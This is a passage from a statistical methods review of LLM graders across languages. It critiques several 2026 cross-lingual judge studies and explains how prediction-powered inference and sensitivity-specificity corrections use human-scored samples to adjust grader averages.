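Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tried to hold the items fixed with less work. They had six models write customer-service dialogues in English and three related languages, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They drew settings such as the industry, the customer's problem and the length in the same way for every language. GPT-5-mini then graded the dialogues. In the February 2026 preprint, the rankings of the six models by grammar, readability and fluency were fairly similar across languages, but this similarity appeared to break down for coherence.

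Chung and Freienthal controlled generation, so they conclude that the instability reflects the grader's behaviour and not real differences between the models. They make the same claim in the abstract of the version in the March 2026 workshop proceedings. Mehrabi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some of the instability comes from the evaluation.

The inference doesn't follow, because identical settings don't produce equally good dialogues in every language. A model that writes excellent English may write poor Estonian, while another model's quality may drop much less. The ranking would then change even if the grader were perfect. GPT-5-mini's own scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, suggest that this happened.

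| Model | Coherence, English | Coherence, Estonian | Fluency, English | Fluency, Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| Llama 70B | 2.98 | 2.93 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Command R | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 | 1.04 |
| Llama 8B | 2.91 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 1.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.90 | 2.72 | 2.97 | 1.17 |

In English, all six models are almost perfectly fluent. On the Estonian set that people also labelled, three of them score close to 1, which the instructions define as text with several odd wordings and grammar mistakes. Native speakers also found problems in the Estonian dialogues, including phrases that sounded translated from English and, in some cases, invented words that made the whole conversation incomprehensible.

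There is a more basic problem with the coherence result, which is that the averages don't show a collapse. English and Estonian put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and two in opposite orders, with one pair tied in English. The Kendall correlation is therefore

$$\tau_b = \frac{12-2}{\sqrt{14 \times 15}} = 0.69$$

The preprint's appendix reports 0.06. For pairs of Finno-Ugric languages, the main text reports correlations of −0.06 and −0.17, but the printed coherence averages give about 0.83 to 0.87. The main text also conflicts with the appendix on Finnish and Hungarian, because the appendix describes their coherence rankings as stable.

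The appendix also lists a correlation of −0.38 between Estonian and Finnish, which is odd because only five of the 15 pairs are reversed. If the other ten pairs were in the same order in both languages, the correlation would be 0.33. It can be negative only if at least six of those ten were tied, so the calculation may have used rounded scores or medians instead of the averages.

Even a correct correlation would mean little here, because the models are nearly tied in English. This is range restriction again, this time among models rather than items. The printed averages and standard deviations imply a little over 100 English dialogues per model, so the difference between 2.99 and 2.98 probably comes from one point on one dialogue. Mixtral and Llama 8B differ by 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.04.

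Other results in the preprint also don't single out the grader. Estonian instructions changed its average scores by at most 0.11 points. In another test, six graders had nearly identical success rates at recovering the original settings from Finnish dialogues, such as the industry or whether the conversation was by email or chat. All six identified the channel correctly only 55% to 57% of the time, although there were just two options. Chung and Freienthal attribute this to ambiguity in the correct answers, since a model told to write an email may produce something that reads like a chat. The graders could also share a weakness in Finnish, but the results don't show that they do.

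Only the Estonian dialogues had human labels. If bilingual raters had scored dialogues in two of the languages, they could have shown whether the models' ranking really differed between those languages. Chung and Freienthal advise checking a grader against people in each language, which is sensible whatever caused the apparent difference.

### Damaging answers on purpose

Another option is to do without raters and make answers worse in a known way. *XQ-MEval* did this with translation errors that native speakers checked. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) automates the whole process. A program takes a good answer and deletes, shuffles or repeats sentences, changes numbers, or removes names. The grader then compares the original with the damaged answer and should always choose the original.

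KC tested a small grader, a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B, in four languages. Excluding ties, the grader chose the original answer 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. When the order of the two answers was swapped, it gave the same verdict 63% to 67% of the time in English, Hindi and Arabic, and 48% of the time in Swahili.

These figures can't reflect careless or harsh raters, because the test used no human raters. But the items still differ between languages, and so does the damage. The program that removes names looks mainly for capitalised words, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. Changing numbers has no effect on an answer without digits, nor does shuffling sentences if the answer has only one. In these cases the "damaged" answer may be identical to the original, and even a perfect grader could only guess or declare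 a tie.

This probably isn't the main reason for the Swahili result. Swahili uses capital letters, and if the grader were really as accurate in Swahili as in English, about half the Swahili pairs would have to be identical to bring its accuracy down to 66%. Hindi, where the name test is most doubtful, had the highest accuracy.

The small sample is a bigger concern. KC got 200 judgements per language from only ten original answers by varying the damage and the order. If judgements about the same original have a correlation of 0.2, those 200 provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The 95% interval for the gap between English and Swahili would then run from roughly −3 to 34 percentage points. The claim that padding misleads the grader more easily in Hindi than in English is based on 10 mistakes out of 40 in Hindi and 3 out of 40 in English, also from ten originals per language.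 KC acknowledges that the sample is too small for stable estimates.

KC also combines accuracy, consistency and two bias penalties into a single reliability score, which is 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili. KC describes this as a 23-point gap that accuracy understates, but the gap is 16.4 points, or 23% in relative terms, and the accuracy gap is slightly larger, at 17.5 points. The average over the four languages is given as 0.614 in the text, but the table has the correct figure of 0.665.

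The method takes little effort and is useful, especially in a language where qualified raters are scarce. Before running the grader, someone should at least check that each damaged answer differs from its original, and preferably have a speaker of the language confirm that it is worse. A good result would still show only that the grader can detect crude damage. A grader can reliably reject an answer with half its sentences missing and still be useless for choosing between two fluent answers that differ in accuracy.

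### The same comparisons in English and Chinese

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) combines parallel items with existing gold labels in a test called Judge-LS. The items come from LLMBar, a set of 419 English instructions, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Most of the pairs are deliberately tricky. GPT-4.1 mini was told to rewrite every item in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English, keeping all the mistakes. Four graders then judged each version with the answers in both orders.

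| Grader | Correct, English | Correct, Chinese | Verdict changes with the language | Verdict changes with answer order, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 15.0% |

Yin emphasises that 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts changed when the language changed, counting the mixed versions. But swapping the two answers in English changed almost as many, as the last column shows. Many of these items seem to be close calls for the graders, so almost any change to the prompt might change the verdict. A study would need a baseline, such as rewording the items in English, to find out how much the language adds.

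The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a language effect. If the changes were only noise on close calls, about as many verdicts should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, about 10% of the verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and 4% went from wrong to right. All four graders were less accurate in Chinese. However, Yin's significance tests treat the two answer orders as independent, which makes the p-values too small, and DeepSeek's drop might not be significant if each item counted once.

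The drop could come from the graders or from the translations. If GPT-4.1 mini accidentally repaired the worse answer or spoiled the better one while translating, the original gold label would be wrong for the Chinese version. Yin checked the translations only mechanically, for missing text, severe shortening and changed numbers. After Yin removed the 19 suspicious items, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed, but the mechanical checks can't detect a subtle repair.

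Having several graders helps here. Suppose the translation reversed the correct answer in a share $t$ of the items, and a grader is otherwise right with probability $a$ in both languages. Its measured accuracy would fall by

$$t(2a-1)$$

The best graders would lose the most, because they would correctly choose the answer that is now better and be marked wrong. With $t = 4\%$, DeepSeek would lose 3.2 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini 2.2. DeepSeek actually lost 3.0 and GPT-4.1 mini 6.2, so bad translations could explain DeepSeek's whole drop, but probably not GPT-4.1 mini's. This is only suggestive evidence that some graders really are worse in Chinese, because the formula assumes that translation errors are equally common in easy and hard items, and the difference between the two drops is uncertain.

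Yin also had the graders compare each correct English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose Chinese more often. Claude Haiku chose the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English one 2.6%. So the graders were less accurate in Chinese but showed no general preference for English. However, a grader given both versions side by side can detect that they match, and it might still score them differently if given each one separately, as the graders in Zhou and colleagues' study were.

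### Agreement without reading the language

In M-GATE, the round-trip translation benchmark, the graders compare only the original English sentence with the English that comes back, so they never handle text in the language being tested. Their agreement with human scores was about as strong for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. Burkert and colleagues write that this directly addresses the concern that model graders become unreliable in low-resource languages.

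Showing the graders only English avoids the concern without answering it, and Burkert and colleagues themselves attribute the steady agreement to this setup. Their grammar test gives a reason to doubt that models could grade the other languages directly. On deliberately difficult sentences in 30 languages, the best model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 0 is chance, and most models were near chance.

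The design is very good at removing confounding, though. Every language uses the same source sentences, and the same three English-speaking linguists scored all the items in the validation sample. The grader's ability to read other languages can't affect the result. However, the design can't separate the two translation steps. A good Tigrinya translation may come back garbled. A bad one may also come back intact, because the same model translates in both directions and its errors can cancel out.

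With so much held fixed, the scores also show a difference between language groups that the correlations miss. On average, the graders scored 0.29 points lower than the linguists for high-resource languages and 0.35 lower for the middle group, but there was no difference for low-resource languages. Low-resource languages therefore get a relative bonus of about 0.3 points out of 5. Burkert and colleagues describe the overall difference of −0.21 as a constant offset that doesn't affect model rankings, which is reasonable within one language but not across these groups. The bonus is uncertain because each group has only 100 items and the sample was balanced across score bands instead of reflecting ordinary use.

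The bonus adds 0.07 to 0.09 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. High-resource European languages average about 0.85 and the lowest-resource languages less than 0.35, so the bonus can't explain the gap. If anything, it makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is. But the same bonus could reverse the order of two languages that score 0.60 and 0.65.

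## Using human scores to correct the grader

The 0.3-point bonus for low-resource languages in M-GATE was found only because three linguists had scored some of the same items as the graders. Once a team has measured a gap like that, it can subtract it without having to decide whether the grader is "valid" in a given language. In Hindi, for example, the grader can score all the answers while people score a random sample of them, and the team can use the sample to estimate how far off the grader's average is.

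### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, for any kind of machine-learning prediction (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, a known tool in survey statistics.

Start with the grader's average over the large set of items that no person has scored. Then, for each item in the human-scored sample, subtract the grader's score from the gold score, and average these gaps. Add the two averages together:

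$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{95\% interval: } \hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{gap}}^2}{n}+\frac{s_y^2}{N}}$$

Here $\tilde y_j$ are the grader's scores for the $N$ unscored items, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the gold scores and the grader's scores for the $n$ sampled items. The standard deviations of the gaps and of the grader's scores are $s_{\text{gap}}$ and $s_y$. The result is right on average even if the grader is very bad, as long as the sample is a random draw from the same kind of items.

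Suppose a grader scores 10,000 answers each in Hindi and English, and people score another 200 in each language. The gaps between the human and grader scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Hindi | English | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's average | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 ± 0.03 |
| Average gap, human minus grader | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.16 |
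| Corrected average | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 ± 0.16 |

Hindi no longer appears to lead English. It could be anywhere from 0.26 points worse to 0.06 points better, so we can't tell which language does better. Running the grader on another 10,000 answers would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human-scored ones. If the true difference is 0.1 points, the team would need about 1,000 human scores per language for an 80% chance of detecting it.

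The ±0.03 in the first row is a correct interval for how the grader would score more answers of this kind, but a reader could easily mistake it for an interval around quality. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how often such intervals miss the true value. They used six machine translation datasets in which people had scored every output, so the true difference between any two systems was known. In each trial, they treated only 20 to 200 inputs as having human scores and added 800 inputs with automatic scores. For GEMBA, a prompted language model, the 95% intervals from the grader's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

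In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test after correction produced too many false positives when few items had human scores. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences instead of using a normal approximation, was more reliable.

### What a correlation saves

The plain correction has a weakness, which is that a poor grader can make the estimate less precise than the human scores alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight $\lambda$:

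$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar x + \lambda\,(\bar y_N - \bar y_n)$$

$\bar x$ is the average gold score in the sample, and $\bar y_N$ and $\bar y_n$ are the grader's averages on the unscored items and on the sample. If the grader scores the sample lower than the rest, the sample probably contains slightly worse answers than usual, so the human average should be adjusted upwards. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. At $\lambda = 0$ the grader's scores have no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the plain correction.

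With many unscored items, the best weight is $r s_x/s_y$, where $r$ is the correlation between grader and gold scores. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{s_x^2}{n}\,(1-r^2)$$

Using the grader reduces the variance of the estimated mean human score from $s_x^2/n$ to $(1-r^2)s_x^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of human scores and $r$ is their correlation with the grader's scores. The estimate is then as precise as one from $n/(1-r^2)$ human scores without the grader, so reaching a given precision takes a fraction $r^2$ fewer human scores.

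| Correlation | Sample is worth, plain correction | Sample is worth, best weight | Human scores saved, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 times its size | 1.19 times | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 36% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 times | 2.78 times | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5 times | 5.26 times | 81% |

(The plain column assumes that the grader's scores and the gold scores have equal spread. The savings also shrink if unscored items are scarce: with 200 scored and 800 unscored, the 2.78 falls to 2.05.)

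For this use, the item-level correlation within one language is direct evidence, provided it is calculated on answers by the model whose average the team wants to know. The team can't estimate the saving from a system-level correlation, even one of 0.95, or from a pooled one. Correcting for attenuation would also be a mistake, because the team has to work with the noisy human scores it has.

Range restriction does less harm here than usual. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.80 in Basque and 0.55 in Spanish, 200 human scores per language would make the corrected averages accurate to ±0.08 in Basque and ±0.06 in Spanish. The Spanish estimate is more precise despite the lower correlation because Spanish scores vary less.

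For comparing two models, the relevant correlation is between the human and grader score differences on each prompt. It shows how well the grader matches people on which model is better and by how much. Gao and colleagues propose choosing a grader by the square of this correlation, averaged over all pairs of models. They also found that both models should answer the same prompts, since using separate prompts raised the variance of the corrected difference by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Parallel items may help in a similar way when comparing languages, but the study didn't test that.

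### Why the saving is usually small

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving in human scores is limited in the case where people most want it, when the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. If scores are right-or-wrong and the grader is right at least half the time, the squared correlation in this case can't exceed 0.5. A correction method that is right on average can therefore at most double the effective size of the human sample, however many items the grader scores.

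A small example shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader is also right in 90 cases. In the best case, the grader rejects all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are correct answers that it also rejects, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The correlation is then 0.67, and the human-scored sample is as informative as one 1.8 times its size. A grader that passes all 100 answers is also right 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human scores needed.

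If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to four. The limit therefore still allows large savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a strong grader scores a weak model. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the value exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 grading on MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Those graders are now outdated, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

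The saving in human labels can also differ between languages even when the grader is equally accurate in all of them. For example, a grader that recognises 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones saves 35% of the human labels in a language where the model being graded is right 60% of the time. It saves only 10% where the model is right 95% of the time, because the right answers it marks as wrong then far outnumber the real errors.

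Raw agreement is an even worse guide. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a pass rate by up to 15 points. If it overstates the rate in one language and understates it in another, the model can appear 30 points better in the first language when it is equally good in both. Han and Kim found on Chatbot Arena that adding more verdicts doesn't remove this bias.

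### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

Prediction-powered inference works for verdicts as well as scores, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. There is also an older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. It needs two rates from the human-scored sample: the sensitivity $q_1$, which is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is right, the grader passes

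$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the grader passes 74% of the answers in both Spanish and Basque. In Spanish it passes 90% of right answers and fails 90% of wrong ones, so the corrected rate is $0.64/0.8 = 80\%$. In Basque it also passes 90% of right answers but fails only 60% of wrong ones, so the corrected rate is $0.34/0.5 = 68\%$, 12 points lower than in Spanish.

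The denominator is a measure of the grader's quality called Youden's $J$. When it is small, it magnifies every error in the other numbers. This shows in the precision of the three possible estimates, if people have labelled 200 random answers in each language and the grader has judged a very large number:

| Method | Spanish, 80% right | Basque, 68% right |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points | ±6.5 points |
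| Sensitivity and specificity | ±5.2 points | ±10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±3.8 points | ±5.5 points |

In Basque, the older correction is clearly worse than ignoring the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same with real data. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for their corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

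They still prefer the older method because it works even when the human-labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the new answers. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and half of the new answers are right. If only a quarter of the human-labelled answers were right, plain prediction-powered inference would estimate 40%, and if three quarters were right, it would estimate 60%. The older formula gives 50% in both cases. It can therefore use the separate batch of weak answers recommended earlier, which must be left out of a prediction-powered average.

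The correction only works if the grader catches weak answers in the sample at the same rate as in ordinary use. If the Basque batch consisted of crudely damaged answers and the grader caught 90% of them instead of 60%, the formula would give 80% for Basque, and the difference from Spanish would disappear.

Borrowing error rates from another language would do the same damage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this kind of borrowing between graded models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as grader, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's was well below zero. The grader's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no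 shared rates could have fitted both.

Weighted prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method is safe with such a poor grader. However, the overestimate was almost the same with a second grader (13.7 points), so the human-labelled sample may have been unrepresentative by chance.

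*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and has a version for graders whose accuracy varies across the data. An evaluator could treat each language as a separate group, but would still need evidence about the error rates in each one.

### What the correction can't repair

All these methods adjust the grader to match the raters, including the raters' biases. If the Hindi raters in the first example are 0.3 points more generous than the English ones, the corrected Hindi average is 0.3 points too high, and Hindi is actually 0.4 points behind English rather than 0.1. Detecting this error requires a link between the two scales, such as bilingual raters.

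The human-scored sample also has to represent the answers the team wants to know about. Suppose the grader is 0.2 points too generous on short Hindi answers and 1 point too generous on long ones. Long answers make up three quarters of ordinary use but only a quarter of the sample, because the team gave its raters mostly short ones to save money. The gap measured in the sample is −0.4, but the gap in ordinary use is −0.8. Weighting short and long answers by their shares in ordinary use would fix this, just as it does for quality bands, but only if someone notices that length matters. Sending raters only the answers on which two graders disagree causes a similar problem, and so does dropping the answers the raters found hard.

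A correction also stops being valid when the grader changes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), partway through data collection, the grader began relying less on the evidence and calling more citations fabricated. The researchers noticed and had some items judged again. They found no sign that the change affected some experimental conditions more than others, but with about 62 items per condition, they couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't determine the direction of the bias by comparing earlier and later verdicts, because the items were different.

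If the team has kept the text of its human-scored items, it can run the new grader on them and recalculate the gap in each language without collecting new human scores. Doing this at regular intervals also catches unannounced changes to the grader. If the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 200 items are enough to estimate the average shift to within 0.07 points. This check is still necessary when the new grader is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight graders and found that the more accurate ones were less affected by the order of the two answers. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

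Grading a new model costs more, because the team needs new human scores for it in each language. The old gap describes how the grader treats the old model's answers, and the grader may favour the new model's style, as Claude Opus favoured Anthropic's models. At 200 scores per model in each language, five models in ten languages require 10,000 human scores. A team that can't afford this may have to compare fewer models or make weaker claims.

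### What to report for each language

Doğruöz and colleagues end their survey of multilingual grading with a checklist for authors and reviewers. For each language in which the authors used the grader, it covers whether they validated it, had people score at least some of the data, and gave confidence estimates. It also covers how they chose the raters, the raters' language skills and expertise, and whether the paper allows for disagreement among them. Fiedler's list adds that a report should state whether and how the scores are corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its intervals cover.

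For the Hindi answers in the first example, with some invented details, the entry could look like this:

| What to state | Hindi |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average quality of one model's answers in ordinary use |
| Grader | Exact version, dates of use, full prompt and its language |
| Items | 10,000 with grader scores only, 200 more drawn at random for human scoring |
| Raters | Three native speakers from northern India, trained on 30 practice items, unable to see the grader's scores |
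| Reliability of the gold scores | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the gold scores | 1.0 |
| Item-level correlation | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.75) |
| Average gap, human minus grader | −0.6 ± 0.11 |
| Corrected average | 3.5 ± 0.11 |
| Link to the English scale | None: no rater scored both languages |
| Last check of the grader on the human-scored items | Date, and the change in the average gap |

When the grader gives verdicts rather than scores, sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval, replace the correlation and the gap. The number of right and wrong answers needs to appear beside them, because a specificity based on 12 wrong answers is almost useless.

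The checklist also covers whether a study tried several graders. This is worth doing because a result that changes with the grader needs more human scores. But a majority vote can't replace correction if the votes share the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking five votes from the small model Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

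The report should also include languages without any human scores, but mark the grader's average for them as uncorrected and leave it out of any ranking of languages. If a team can pay for only a few hundred more human scores, they are usually more useful in these languages than in English, where the gap between the grader and human scorers is already known.
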